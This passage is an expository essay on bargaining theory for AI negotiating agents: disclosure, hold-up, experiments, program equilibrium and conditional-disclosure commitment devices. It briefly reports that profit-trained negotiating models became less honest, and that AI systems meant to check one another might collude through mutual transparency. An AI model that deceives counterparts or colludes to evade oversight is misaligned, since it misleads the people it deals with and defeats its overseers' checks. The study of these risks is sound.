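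If the seller names the price, *b* is zero, and an exposure cost of one cent keeps the buyer silent, so the expected loss of 1.8 remains. If *b* is 0.1, disclosure would give him 0.6 and her 5.4. An exposure cost of 1 would then keep him from disclosing, even though disclosure would leave the two of them 5 better off in total after that cost. She would promise him a discount for the proof, but once she had seen it she would do better to ask 6, so he needs a promise that binds her.

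A buyer can also lose merely by being able to prove his value. Suppose he returns every month, and each month his value is equally likely to be 10 or 6. Without proof, the seller does best to ask 6 every time, since asking 10 would earn her only 5 on average. The buyer keeps 4 in the months when his value is 10, or 2 a month on average. Now suppose his agent can prove his value. When it is 6, proving it earns him 6*b*, so he does. The seller then knows that a silent buyer's value is 10 and asks for 10, so he does better to prove that value too and keep 10*b*. His average is now 8*b*, which is less than 2 if *b* is below a quarter. In that case, an owner who foresaw this would prefer an agent that could prove nothing, even though each disclosure benefits him when he makes it.

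When both sides have something to reveal, each would rather the other went first, because once one side shows its limit, the other can push the deal close to it. The rice buyer and seller may therefore both wait, even though each would accept an even split at $1.50.

### Revealing only part

Unraveling works differently in a competitive market, or when the seller sets her own price, than in a bargain where the other side has market power. Glode, Opp and Zhang (2018), in *Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions*, point out that in Grossman's and Milgrom's models the party that discloses faces no one with market power. They study a buyer who faces a take-it-or-leave-it price, so his private information is his only source of profit. He always gains by revealing some of it but never wants to reveal all of it.

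In one of their examples, the buyer's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 2. Suppose the good is worth 0.5 to the seller. If the buyer reveals nothing, she asks 1.25 and the sale fails a quarter of the time. His expected gain is 0.28 and hers is 0.56. If he proved his exact value, she would ask that price and he would gain nothing. If he proves only whether his value is above or below 1.25, she asks 1.25 when it is above and 1 when it is below, and the sale always goes through. His expected gain rises to 0.31 and hers to 0.69.

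Glode and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, there is always a partial disclosure of this kind that secures every worthwhile trade and benefits both sides. In their main model, the buyer chooses what to disclose before he learns his value, but the result also holds if he chooses afterwards, provided the seller draws reasonable inferences from unexpected disclosures. An agent could make such a disclosure with a zero-knowledge proof that the limit in its prompt is below 1.25, if the seller had reason to believe that the prompt contained the principal's real limit.

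Imperfect checks can have a similar effect. In the earlier example, buyers who value a good at 10 show a forged prompt with a limit of 6, and the seller catches 36% of the forgeries. Of every 100 buyers, 75 pass the check and pay 6, including 45 who value the good at 10. The other 25 pay 10. The seller earns an average of 7 per buyer, the same as with no check. The successful forgers' gains average 1.8 across all buyers, which equals the entire amount lost when buyers' limits were secret. A perfect check would give the seller all 8.8. Buyers as a group would therefore prefer the imperfect check, which gives the owners of buying agents a reason to resist better verification.

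### Secrecy and investment

So far the values have been fixed, but a bargainer can often raise the value of a deal in advance, and may be willing to do so only if the other side can't see the result. Economists call this the hold-up problem. *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments* (Krähmer, 2024) gives the example of a manufacturer that depends on a single supplier for a critical part. If the manufacturer improves its product, the part becomes worth more to it, and the supplier can raise the price.

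Suppose the part is worth 6 to the manufacturer, or 10 if it first spends 2 on improvements. The improvements add 4 in value at a cost of 2. But if the supplier can see what the part is worth and sets the price, it will charge 10, and the manufacturer will have spent 2 for nothing. The manufacturer therefore doesn't invest, and the firms' combined gain is 6 instead of 8. A purchasing agent that let the supplier read its price limit would put the manufacturer in this position.

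Secrecy restores some reason to invest, because the supplier might charge only 6. The supplier would charge 6 if it expected no investment, which would make investing profitable, but 10 if it expected investment, which would make investing unprofitable. In equilibrium, the manufacturer invests 60% of the time and the supplier charges 10 half the time. The manufacturer breaks even on its investment and the supplier earns 6 on average. With a single offer, then, secrecy leaves the firms' total at 6, because some sales now fail.

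Two changes to the example make secrecy useful:

- The supplier can make repeated offers with little time between them. Gul (2001), in *Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem*, proves that the buyer then invests efficiently, which in this example would raise the total to 8. The seller still takes all of the surplus, so it is the supplier that profits from being unable to look.
- Further improvements cost progressively more. Say that the manufacturer can choose its probability *f* of reaching a value of 10, at a cost of 2*f* + 2*f*². It chooses 0.5, and the supplier does best to charge 6. The total is 6.5, the most that is possible at these costs, and the manufacturer keeps 0.5 of it. If the supplier could see the part's value, the total would be 6 again.

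*Information and bargaining in the hold‐up problem* (Lau, 2008) asks how much the seller should know to maximize the buyer and seller's total gain. More secrecy encourages the buyer to invest but causes more sales to fail. With one offer, the total gain is highest when the seller knows something about the buyer's value but not everything. With repeated offers, it is highest when she knows nothing about it. *Information control in the hold‐up problem* explains that the buyer invests in the hope that the seller will underestimate his value and charge too little, while sales fail when she overestimates it.

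Secrecy doesn't always help. Krähmer reports that in Hermalin and Katz's model of investment with uncertain returns, giving the seller a signal of the buyer's value can strengthen or weaken the buyer's incentive to invest. Skrzypacz (2004) shows in *Bargaining under Asymmetric Information and the Hold-up Problem* that bargainers may choose investments because they widen the information gap, even when this lowers the total surplus. The owner of an AI agent might similarly pay to make the agent harder to read.

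These models assume that the buyer has already invested and that the seller has most or all of the bargaining power. Under those conditions, transparent agents could complete every worthwhile trade and still leave their principals poorer, because ex post efficiency depends only on the parties' current values, and the buyer's might have been higher with more investment.

### What opponents do with the information

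Experiments with people show who loses when a bargainer's stake becomes public. In *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1979) had pairs of players divide lottery tickets. The two players had cash prizes of different sizes, and a player with 70% of the tickets had a 70% chance of winning their own prize. If the pair failed to agree, both got nothing. Since each player could only win or not win, standard theory predicted that they would split the tickets evenly, whatever the size of the prizes.

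Roth (1986) reports in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* that players who knew only their own prize settled very close to 50–50. When both knew both prizes and the prizes differed, agreements clustered around either the even split or the split that gave both players the same expected winnings. If the prizes are $20 and $5, the second split gives the $20 player only 20% of the tickets, so each player expects $4.

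Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then worked out whose knowledge mattered. One player always had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, but the researchers varied which of them knew both prizes and whether the instructions told both players who knew what. The 20–80 cluster appeared only when the $5 player knew both prizes. The $20 player's average earnings depended on what his opponent knew, but not on whether he knew his opponent's prize. In this game, the $20 player therefore had good reason to hide the size of his prize.

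The experiment also shows where hard evidence might help. Disagreements were most common, at 33%, when the $5 player knew both prizes, the $20 player did not, and the $5 player was unaware of the $20 player's ignorance. The $20 player would doubt that the opponent's prize was only $5, and the opponent could not tell whether this doubt was sincere or a bargaining ploy. Proof of the $5 prize would have removed the doubt. Without it, in the pairs whose instructions did not say who knew what, extra disagreements cancelled out the $5 players' better terms, so on average those players gained nothing from knowing more.

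To affect the split, the information had to support a claim that the other player would take seriously. Roth, Malouf and Murnighan ran an experiment with prizes stated in chips. Each player knew how many chips the opponent could win but not what they were worth. Players split the tickets about evenly, however many chips each could win. So the damage from a disclosure may depend less on how much it reveals than on whether it gives the other side an argument for a larger share.

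### A record of giving in

An agent's code can reveal when it will back down as well as what a deal is worth to it. Suppose two bargainers are dividing 100 and have demanded 80 and 50. Each must either repeat its demand or accept the other's offer. The first can accept 50, or repeat its demand and get 80 if the other gives in and nothing otherwise. Repeating gives it more on average if the chance that the other will also repeat is below 3/8. If the other is a program whose code accepts anything above 19, it will accept the 20 it has been offered, so that chance is zero.

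In *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, Roth and Schoumaker (1982) tested this reasoning with 30 students, half of whom had a $40 prize and half a $10 prize. The students divided lottery tickets in 25 games under the rules just described. In one group, the first 15 opponents were secretly a computer, and the $40 players learned that opponents never gave in while the $10 players learned that they always did. In a second group, the computer steered both kinds of player toward an even split. A third group played only against each other. From the sixteenth game on, everyone played real opponents and could see how those opponents had behaved in games 11 to 15.

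In the last ten games, the $40 players with a visible record of conceding averaged 27.3% of the tickets when they reached agreement. Those in the even-split group averaged 49.7%, and those who had never played against the computer averaged 43.2%. The differences did not fade over the ten games.

The experiment was small, and it cannot separate the effect of the displayed records from that of the players' own games, because players learned what to expect from both. But an agent's code predicts its future concessions better than five past games do, so an agent that visibly gives in could face more pressure than the players did. By the same reasoning, an agent that can show it will not give in has an advantage, unless it faces another agent built the same way.

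### When people can choose

In those experiments the researchers decided what each player would learn. In *Bargaining with Voluntary Disclosure and Endogenous Matching* (Davis and Hyndman, 2025), players with private information chose whether to show hard evidence of it before negotiating. When a player already had a partner, theory predicted that low types, with whom a deal was worth less, would disclose more often than high types, because a partner who expected too much might refuse to settle. When players could disclose before choosing partners, theory predicted that in some cases high types would disclose more, to attract a better partner. The human players' behavior supported many of the predictions, including these two reasons for disclosing.

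The 2022 working paper on the same experiment reports that disclosure could help the informed player, especially a low type, once players had partners. But sophisticated partners could infer a silent player's type and use this to earn more. When players could disclose before choosing partners, disclosure did not benefit any type of informed player. So a high type may disclose mainly to avoid being mistaken for a low type, and end up no better off than if disclosure had been impossible.

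People also interpret silence less harshly than the theory assumes. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015), receivers were not skeptical enough of senders who withheld information, so senders did not always disclose. Behavior moved slowly toward complete unraveling only when receivers learned after each round what senders had withheld. In Pecorino and Van Boening's (2019) experiment on pretrial bargaining, plaintiffs could pay to reveal how strong their case was. Of the strong plaintiffs, 67% did so, and 75% of the weak ones stayed silent, whereas theory predicted 100% for both. Weak plaintiffs who revealed their type earned less.

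### Language models that know the other side's limit

Language models do not yet exploit this kind of knowledge well. In the grocery experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, a buyer and a seller each submitted a price and a message in up to six rounds. They traded at the midpoint between their prices as soon as the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Each of the five models played 320 games against itself, 80 in each of four conditions. In the first, both agents knew both limits. In the second, only the buyer did, and in the third, only the seller did. In the fourth, each agent knew only its own limit and the range containing the other's.

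When both agents knew both limits, they split the gains almost evenly. When only one agent knew both, the other took most of the gains with all five models, the opposite of what game theory predicts. Less-informed buyers took 58% to 70% of the gains, and less-informed sellers took 62% to 68%. Compared with when neither side knew the other's limit, these shares were 15 to 18 percentage points higher for buyers and 5 to 21 points higher for sellers. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the less-informed agents opened with ambitious prices and the better-informed agents conceded toward those prices.

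This result appears to show that revealing a limit helps the agent that reveals it, but the agents did not choose to reveal anything. The researchers wrote one side's limit into the other's prompt. The goods also cost at most a few dollars, and no agent could learn from one game to the next. Most importantly, nobody had trained the models to bargain.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own profit against an untrained copy. When only the buyer knew the other side's limit, training increased the buyer's share of the gains by 34 or 37 percentage points, depending on the training method. When neither side knew the other's limit, the same buyer improved by only 14 or 10 points. Part of this difference may arise because the buyer had trained knowing the seller's limit. Training a seller that knew the buyer's limit raised the price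 by 35% or 47% of the available gains. With the 47% increase, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

An agent that safely reveals its limit to today's general-purpose models could therefore lose heavily by revealing it to one trained for profit. Training also lowered the agents' honesty scores, by 0.35 for the buyer and by up to 0.72 for the seller, on the scale from 0 to 4. A model trained to play both roles against itself closed fewer deals than before, and when only one side knew both limits, the two sides together lost up to 14% of the available gains.

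An agent's level of patience may be even riskier to reveal than its price limit. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between a model acting as a supplier and a model acting as a buyer with private information about demand. The level of patience set in an agent's prompt had the strongest influence on how the two sides divided the gains, accounting for 90% of the explained variance. A counterpart that could read an instruction to settle quickly would have good reason to wait.

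But Liang and Xu's results also show how much bargainers could gain from ending the uncertainty. The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations, but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. The delay destroyed 21% to 34% of the surplus. Disclosure that removed the delay could leave both sides better off, if the agent that disclosed received enough of the recovered surplus.

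### When disclosure pays

Disclosure helps the discloser most reliably when several parties compete to deal with her. A seller who proves that her good is worth 40 to several rival buyers can expect them to bid the price up to about 40. If she said nothing, they would take her silence as a sign that the good is worth less. When she can sell to only one buyer, and he names the price, the same proof gets her no more than the least she would accept.

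Bargaining power, like rivals, can give a buyer a reason to disclose. Suppose the low-value buyer can expect half of the gains once his value is known. If he stays silent, he faces a price of 10, which is more than he is willing to pay. Proving his value therefore gains him 3, and he will disclose unless exposure would harm him by more than that. If the seller would ask only 6 of a silent buyer, as she did of the monthly buyer, a buyer with a value of 10 gains 4 by staying silent. He would disclose only if he could expect more than 40% of the gains.

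The effect also depends on which fact the agent proves. A buyer with a written quote of 4 from another supplier can show it to the seller, who must then match it or lose the sale. The quote doesn't reveal what the good is worth to him, and showing it helps him even if the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. But once buyers routinely show their quotes, a seller will assume that a buyer who shows none has none, and will charge him more.

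## Disclosure that depends on the other side's commitments

A buyer who gains nothing by proving his value could offer the proof only in return for a commitment from the seller. In the one-offer example, the seller asks 10 and loses the 30% of buyers who value the good at 6. Suppose the agent of a buyer in this group will prove his value only if the seller's agent first binds itself to ask 5 of anyone who proves a value of 6. The buyer then gains 1 by disclosing. The seller still asks 10 of everyone else, so she earns 8.5 on average instead of 7.

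Conditional disclosure means revealing information only if the other side has committed to using it in a stated way. DiGiovanni and Clifton work out how much it can achieve in general, and their result is the strongest reply to the objection that disclosure weakens a bargainer.

### An army with a weak point

The main example is a dispute between two countries over territory. Country 1 proposes a split. If country 2 rejects it, they fight and the winner takes all of it. Both know how strong country 1 is, but only country 2 knows whether its own army is strong or weak.

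Suppose the territory is worth 1 and country 2 is strong with probability 0.3. It would win a war with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A strong country 2 therefore expects 0.6 from war and a weak one expects 0.2. Each accepts any offer at least that good, so country 1 has two sensible offers:

- It can offer 0.6, which country 2 always accepts, and keep 0.4.
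- It can offer 0.2. A weak country 2 accepts, which leaves country 1 with 0.8. A strong one fights, and country 1 expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. On average country 1 gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

Country 1 offers 0.2, and war breaks out with probability 0.3. Each war wastes 0.2, so the expected loss is 0.06. With these figures, country 1 would risk this offer whenever it thought the probability of a strong army was less than two-thirds.

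Country 2 could invite inspectors to see how strong its army is, but they would also learn which of two sites is the army's weak point. Suppose that a sneak attack on the weak site gains country 1 0.05 and costs country 2 0.1, and that an attack on the other site costs country 1 0.1. Without an inspection, country 1 won't launch a sneak attack, because guessing the site would lose it 0.025 on average. After an inspection, it would offer a strong country 2 the 0.6 it needs to settle and then attack the weak site, leaving country 2 with 0.5. A strong country 2 therefore does better to refuse the inspectors and fight.

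A single inspection would reveal both country 2's strength and its weak point. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) expect AI agents to face the same problem if they can prove something about themselves only by handing over all their code or weights. They argue that if country 2 could prove its strength while hiding its weak point, it would want to do so, and no conditions on disclosure would be necessary. This doesn't quite hold when country 1 makes the only offer. A strong country 2 gets 0.6 from war and 0.6 from the offer that its proof would bring, so it has no particular reason to prove its strength.

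Conditional disclosure deals with both problems. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to a particular split for each strength they might find, and to not attacking the weak point. In Clifton's version, the two sides hold a lottery for the territory instead of fighting, and country 2 has the same chance of winning the lottery as it would have had of winning the war.

### Rules that respond to rules

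In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, players learn their own types and then simultaneously choose commitment devices. A player's device is a rule that determines, based on the other players' devices, which of those players will learn the player's type and what action the player will take.

Rules that depend on one another can contradict one another. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The paper avoids this problem by making each rule respond to the text of the other rule instead of the resulting price. A newspaper would accept an advertisement only if it produced one definite price for every advertisement the other shop might place. DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices likewise respond to which device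 the other player has adopted.

Feasibility is one of two conditions that determine which results the players can reach. A set of payoffs is feasible if some plan produces it. A plan states what everyone does for every combination of types and may use a random signal that all players can see, such as a public coin toss.

Payoffs are interim individually rational if each player, knowing only its own type, expects at least its floor. The floor is the most a player could get if all the others pooled their information, kept it from that player and tried to hold its payoff down.

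In the war example, the worst country 2 can do to country 1 is reject every offer. Country 1 then fights a strong army 30% of the time and a weak one 70% of the time, so its floor is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48. The worst country 1 can do to country 2 is offer nothing and attack one of the two sites at random, although this also hurts country 1. The attack lowers country 2's payoff by 0.05 on average, so country 2's floor is 0.55 if it is strong and 0.15 if it is weak.

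### The folk theorem

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the payoffs players can reach in equilibrium are exactly those that are feasible and give every player at least its floor. This is a folk theorem, similar to the one for repeated games. Every ex post efficient deal that respects the floors can therefore be reached in equilibrium.

The proof constructs the devices:

1. Choose any plan that meets the two conditions. For example, country 2 receives 0.6 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, and nobody attacks.
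2. Give each player a device that compares every other player's device with the one that the plan assigns to it. If they all match, the device discloses its owner's type and carries out its owner's part of the plan.
3. If one player has adopted a different device, the others keep their types from that player and act so as to hold it to its floor. They still disclose to one another, so they have the information they need to do this together.
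4. A player that is thinking of switching devices can expect at most its floor if it switches and at least its floor if it doesn't. It has no reason to switch.

No other payoffs are possible in equilibrium. Every equilibrium outcome results from some plan, so its payoffs are feasible. And a player getting less than its floor could do better by adopting a device that ignores the others and takes its best action.

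### What earlier theorems left out

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, proved an early theorem of this kind by extending his program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. With more players, the program also contains a punishment for each player, which it uses if that player's program differs. The programs contain no loops, so they always finish. Tennenholtz assumed that the players know one another's payoffs, so they have nothing to disclose.

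His programs could choose at random, but only independently of each other, and Kalai and colleagues point out that this rules out some efficient outcomes. In one of their games, a player who fights alone gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. The players can average 5 each only by tossing a coin to decide who gives way. If they decide independently and fight with the same probability, neither can expect more than about 3.1. Kalai and colleagues therefore let the devices hold a joint lottery that neither side can bias.

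*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) adds private information that players cannot prove. They can therefore reach only payoffs that are also incentive compatible, meaning that no type would gain by pretending to be another.

This extra condition rules out guaranteed peace in the war example. A plan that avoids every war must give both types of country 2 the same average share, because a type that expected less would claim to be the other. Country 1 must get at least 0.48, so country 2's share can't exceed 0.52. But a strong country 2 must get at least 0.55. No plan can satisfy both requirements, so every equilibrium involves some risk of war or a sneak attack.

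DiGiovanni and Clifton drop the condition because their players can prove their types. A weak country 2 would still like to receive the strong country's 0.6, but it would have to disclose a strong army that it does not have. If it stays silent, its device no longer matches the plan and country 1 punishes it.

The same change removes the obstacle that Myerson and Satterthwaite found. Suppose a buyer and a seller, whose values fall anywhere between 0 and 1, agree to trade at the midpoint between his value and her cost whenever his value is higher. With a cost of 0.4 and a value of 0.6, they trade at 0.5. Without proof, the plan would fail because he would claim a value of 0.41 and pay about 0.405. Requiring proof prevents that lie. Either trader can refuse to trade and get zero, and the plan never leaves anyone with less than that. Every worthwhile sale goes through, and the two traders get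 the whole expected gain of 1/6 with no subsidy. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still holds, but it applies to traders who can lie about their values.

Peters and Szentes (2012) had already studied devices that disclose their owner's type and punish anyone who doesn't do the same. As DiGiovanni and Clifton describe them, these devices disclose the type no matter what the other side does, so even a side being punished learns it. In the war example, country 1 could reject the plan, still learn where the weak point was, and attack it. It would then expect 0.53 from war instead of 0.48, so the threat of war would deter it less. A device that withholds the secret from anyone who rejects the plan avoids this loss of deterrence.

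### When conditions are unnecessary

Conditional disclosure adds nothing if ordinary unraveling already leads every type to reveal itself. It may also add nothing if agents can prove part of what they know, because once unraveling has revealed some facts, an efficient plan may be incentive compatible for the rest. If country 2 could prove its strength without revealing its weak point, the split would not depend on where the weak point is, and country 2 would have no reason to lie about it.

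But partial proof doesn't always prevent fighting. The 2022 version describes a village whose warriors are camped somewhere on a mountain, with tougher warriors higher up. An invader would land as close to the warriors as it could, while the villagers want it to land as far from the village as possible. The villagers can prove as much or as little as they like about the camp's position. Villages with warriors high on the mountain disclose the position. The rest stay silent, because an invader who has to guess will land farther from the village than one who knows. With fighting costs of 0.1 on each side, about 62% of villages stay silent, and all of them end up fighting. In at least some of these fights, both sides would have preferred an available settlement.

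Another example is a contest between two firms in which both pay their bids and only the higher bidder wins. The prize's value to each firm is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, and a firm that values the prize at *s* bids *s*²/2. The bids add up to 1/3 on average, half the prize's average value to the winner. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the lower value could bid nothing and the other could bid a token amount, which would roughly double each firm's expected gain.

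Whoever collects the bids would lose almost as much as the firms saved. Under the theorem, a deal counts as efficient if it is efficient for the players, even when, as here, the players are running a cartel. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study programs that read each other's code with this danger in mind, since AI systems meant to check one another might use their mutual transparency to collude.

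### Programs that run one another

The devices in the proof cooperate only with one exact set of devices. If a developer added a blank space to an agent's code, the other side would no longer recognize it and would punish it. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, set out to make cooperation less fragile.

Each program can search for a proof that the other will cooperate, like the suspicious program that Critch and colleagues studied. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) showed that such programs can cooperate without having identical code. Oesterheld's programs instead run the other program to see what it does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that this is easy to implement and works even when the other program is hard to interpret, which helps if it is a neural network.

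Programs that simulate each other can run forever. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit the program "do whatever the other program would do against me". To make its choice, program A runs program B, which starts by running A, which starts by running B, and so on without end.

Oesterheld's programs escape by cooperating without looking, with a small probability *e*, and simulating the other program the rest of the time:

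1. Each run has a chance *e* of stopping the chain. If *e* is 0.01, the chain lasts about 100 runs on average.
2. The run that stops the chain cooperates.
3. The run that called it sees cooperation and copies it, and so does each run above it, back to the start. Two such programs therefore always cooperate.
4. Against a program that always defects, the first run cooperates 1% of the time and defects 99% of the time. Defecting against it hardly pays.

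Private information makes this harder because a player can't carry out its part of a plan that depends on everyone's types until it knows those types. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program therefore has to work out both whether the other program will disclose its type and whether it will carry out its part of the plan. Each run can start two more, so the number of runs can double at every level. If each run decided independently whether to stop, new runs would start faster than old ones finished, and the process might never end.

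The solution is to make one shared random draw for each level, so that all the runs on that level make the same decision. The process ends when the draws on two consecutive levels fall below *e*. The programs on one of these levels then disclose without looking, and those on the other act on what they learn. The programs can see the draws but not which level they are on, because a program that knew it was only being simulated could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

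The price is a small opening for cheats. A program that departs from the plan faces certain punishment only if neither of the first two levels cooperates without looking, which has a probability of (1 − *e*)². DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that nobody can gain more than

*u* × (1/(1 − *e*)² − 1)

by submitting a different program, where *u* is the largest payoff that any player can get in the game. At *e* = 0.01 this is about 0.02*u*. In the war example *u* is just over 1, so a cheat gains at most about 0.02, compared with an expected loss of 0.06 from war.

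Reducing *e* shrinks this opening but lengthens the computation. Two low draws in a row take about 10,000 levels on average when *e* is 0.01, and about 110 when *e* is 0.1, but at 0.1 the limit on cheating rises to 0.23*u*. Computing 10,000 levels of doubling directly would be impossible, but identical runs on the same level read the same draws and give the same answers, so a computer could store the answers and reuse them. With two players, that leaves about two different runs per level. If each needed a run of Solberg's converted model, at 0.13 cents, the total would be about $26, which is trivial in a dispute over territory but far too much when bargaining over a kilogram of rice. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* models such costs by reducing players' payoffs the longer their programs run.

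Simulation has other limits. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* finds that Oesterheld's programs can't enforce all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem, even with two players. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program covers every payoff in their theorem, but it leaves the small opening for cheats and depends on the shared draws. It also cuts some simulations short, so it occasionally punishes a program that would have cooperated.

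Nobody had built the program out of neural networks when they wrote. They think learned strategies could replace the parts that make the final decisions, and they note that Hutter (2021) had done this for programs of Oesterheld's simpler kind.

### Whether country 1 would agree

The theorem shows that an efficient equilibrium exists, but not that the players will choose it or that each of them would be better off than without the devices. The table compares the war example without disclosure to three efficient deals that conditional disclosure could support.

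| | Country 2 if strong | Country 2 if weak | Country 1 on average | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Lottery at the odds of war | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Strong country 2 gets half of what peace saves | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Country 2 gets only its war payoff | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0 |

The lottery leaves country 1 worse off than its gamble does, even though it gives each side its chance of winning without the losses from fighting. Country 2 receives 0.1 more than its war payoff whether it is strong or weak, and a weak country 2 would never have fought. Country 1 would give up 0.1 every time to avoid a war in which the two sides lose 0.06 on average. If refusing the lottery took the countries back to the original game, country 1 would refuse.

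In the last deal, country 1 keeps the whole saving of 0.06. Country 2 is no better off than if it had never opened its army to inspection, so the objection that the discloser gains nothing applies again. A deal like the one in the third row leaves nobody worse off and gives a strong country 2 a reason to disclose.

All three deals are equilibria under the theorem because each gives country 1 more than its floor of 0.48. Country 1 keeps to the lottery because country 2's device will reject every offer and fight if country 1's device is not the expected one. This threat has to be binding, because country 1 could respond by offering 0.25, and a weak country 2 would lose 0.05 by fighting instead of accepting. Country 1 can't avoid this threat by declining to adopt a device. Kalai and colleagues give their players that option, as do DiGiovanni and Clifton, but the other side's device can treat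 it as a refusal and punish it.

Commitment devices can protect the party that discloses, but they do so by giving it a way to harm the other side. Country 1 gets 0.62 when neither side can disclose or commit, but could get as little as 0.48 when both can.

This weakens Clifton's conclusion that agents would disclose conditionally unless it were infeasible. Country 1 might be able to join the lottery but prefer to gamble. His own list of the causes of conflict allows for agents that settle on a worse equilibrium or misjudge one another.

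Mismatched devices could make war more likely. Suppose country 1 adopts the device for the deal that gives it 0.68 and country 2 adopts the device for the lottery. Neither device is paired with the one it requires, so both carry out their punishments and war is certain. Without any devices, the probability of war was 0.3. Disclosure does not solve the separate problem of how agents might agree on one of several efficient deals.

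### What the theorem assumes

The theorem rests on four demanding assumptions:

- **Agents disclose their true types.** In the model, a player can't disclose a type that it does not have. This excludes forgery, and it also excludes honest mistakes. An agent that can't predict how long it would hold out has no true type to hand over, and a buyer who writes a false limit into his agent's prompt gets around the rule entirely.
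- **Devices bind the agents that adopt them.** Country 2 is safe only if country 1 really can't attack after it has learned where the weak point is. This depends on whether the disclosed code governs the running agent. It also depends on the device covering every way of using the secret. Country 1 might keep its promise in this dispute and exploit the weak point in the next one, or sell the location to a third country. The model contains a single game, so these possibilities don't arise.
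- **The agents' designs are compatible.** Each device has to recognize that the other meets its conditions. In a neural network a commitment may exist only as a pattern in the weights, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had worked together. Duclaux and colleagues add that full access to the other side's program is a strong assumption. Often an outsider can only send questions to a model, or knows only which family of models it belongs to.
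- **Reading the code does not reveal the secret.** To check a device, the other side has to read it, and the agent's private information may sit in the same files. A buyer's agent that disclosed its prompt to prove that it would share his limit only on certain terms would already have shared the limit.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* does not require agents to have compatible designs or read each other's code. Each agent proposes an action, looks at the other proposals and decides whether to accept them all. The proposals become binding only if everyone accepts, which makes cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. However, all the agents in this model observe the same state of the world, so it addresses the inability to commit but not private information.

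DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest two ways to keep private information out of the code that the other side reads. An agent could be built in separate parts, so that it can show its strategy while hiding its private information. That would work for a price limit stored in its own file, but not for a disposition spread through the weights. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed box, as in Clifton's proposal. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything that the other side's device had refused to disclose. No mediator would have to judge the bargain, but both sides would have to trust the box.

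## Protecting the principal's confidential preferences

An agent that can show its strategy while hiding its secrets may still not have permission to show anything. The second half of the fourth premise is that the principal allows disclosure. In most sales, the facts worth proving belong to the principal, who may want to keep them private even when proving them would improve the current deal.

### What an agent's files contain

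An agent must know something about its principal to bargain well. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) simulated consumer negotiations, such as refund disputes, medical bills and second-hand sales, in which a language model acts for a principal. Each agent's prompt stated the worst terms its principal would accept and a better figure that the agent could accept without asking. The agent's memory mixed useful facts with an average of 5.3 sensitive ones, such as a diagnosis or an account balance. It also included an average of 0.9 facts that would weaken the agent's position, such as a deadline or the lack of an alternative. In 28% of the situations, the agent had documents that it could share only with the principal's consent.

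A counterparty that read these files to confirm the price limit would also see the diagnosis. The principal may not have the right to release some of the contents. For example, a company's purchasing agent might hold quotes that other suppliers gave in confidence, and showing one to win a discount could break a promise to the supplier that gave it.

Liu takes the duties of such an agent from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law on people who act for others. An agent must be loyal, stay within its authority, keep the principal's confidences, and be candid and diligent. An agent that let every counterparty read its files would breach the duty of confidentiality even if each deal turned out well. The principal could consent to the disclosure, but has reasons to refuse.

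### Later deals

Disclosing a fact may help in one deal but do harm in the next. *Conditional Recall* gives the example of a pharmacist who sells a customer one pill a day for two days. The customer's value for a pill is the same on both days and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The pills cost the pharmacist nothing, and she sets a new price each day.

In equilibrium the seller asks 0.3 on the first day. If the customer buys, she concludes that his value is at least 0.6 and asks 0.6 on the second day. If he refuses, she asks 0.3 again. A customer who values the pill at 0.5 refuses on the first day, because buying would gain him 0.2 but lose him the same gain on the second day, when she would ask 0.6. He loses nothing by waiting, but a pill worth 0.5 to him goes unsold on the first day. If his agent had proved his value on the first day, she would ask 0.5 on the second and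 he would gain nothing from that sale.

The paper proposes that the pharmacist's software provably delete the record of each sale, so that the customer's information can't be used against him. She would then treat him as a stranger on both days and ask 0.5 each time. Her expected income would rise from 0.45 to 0.5, but his expected gain would fall from about 0.33 to 0.25, because he would no longer get the low price she had offered to win his first purchase.

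### Proving a single fact

Perhaps the principal need not release the value itself. A zero-knowledge proof could show only that the limit is above some figure.

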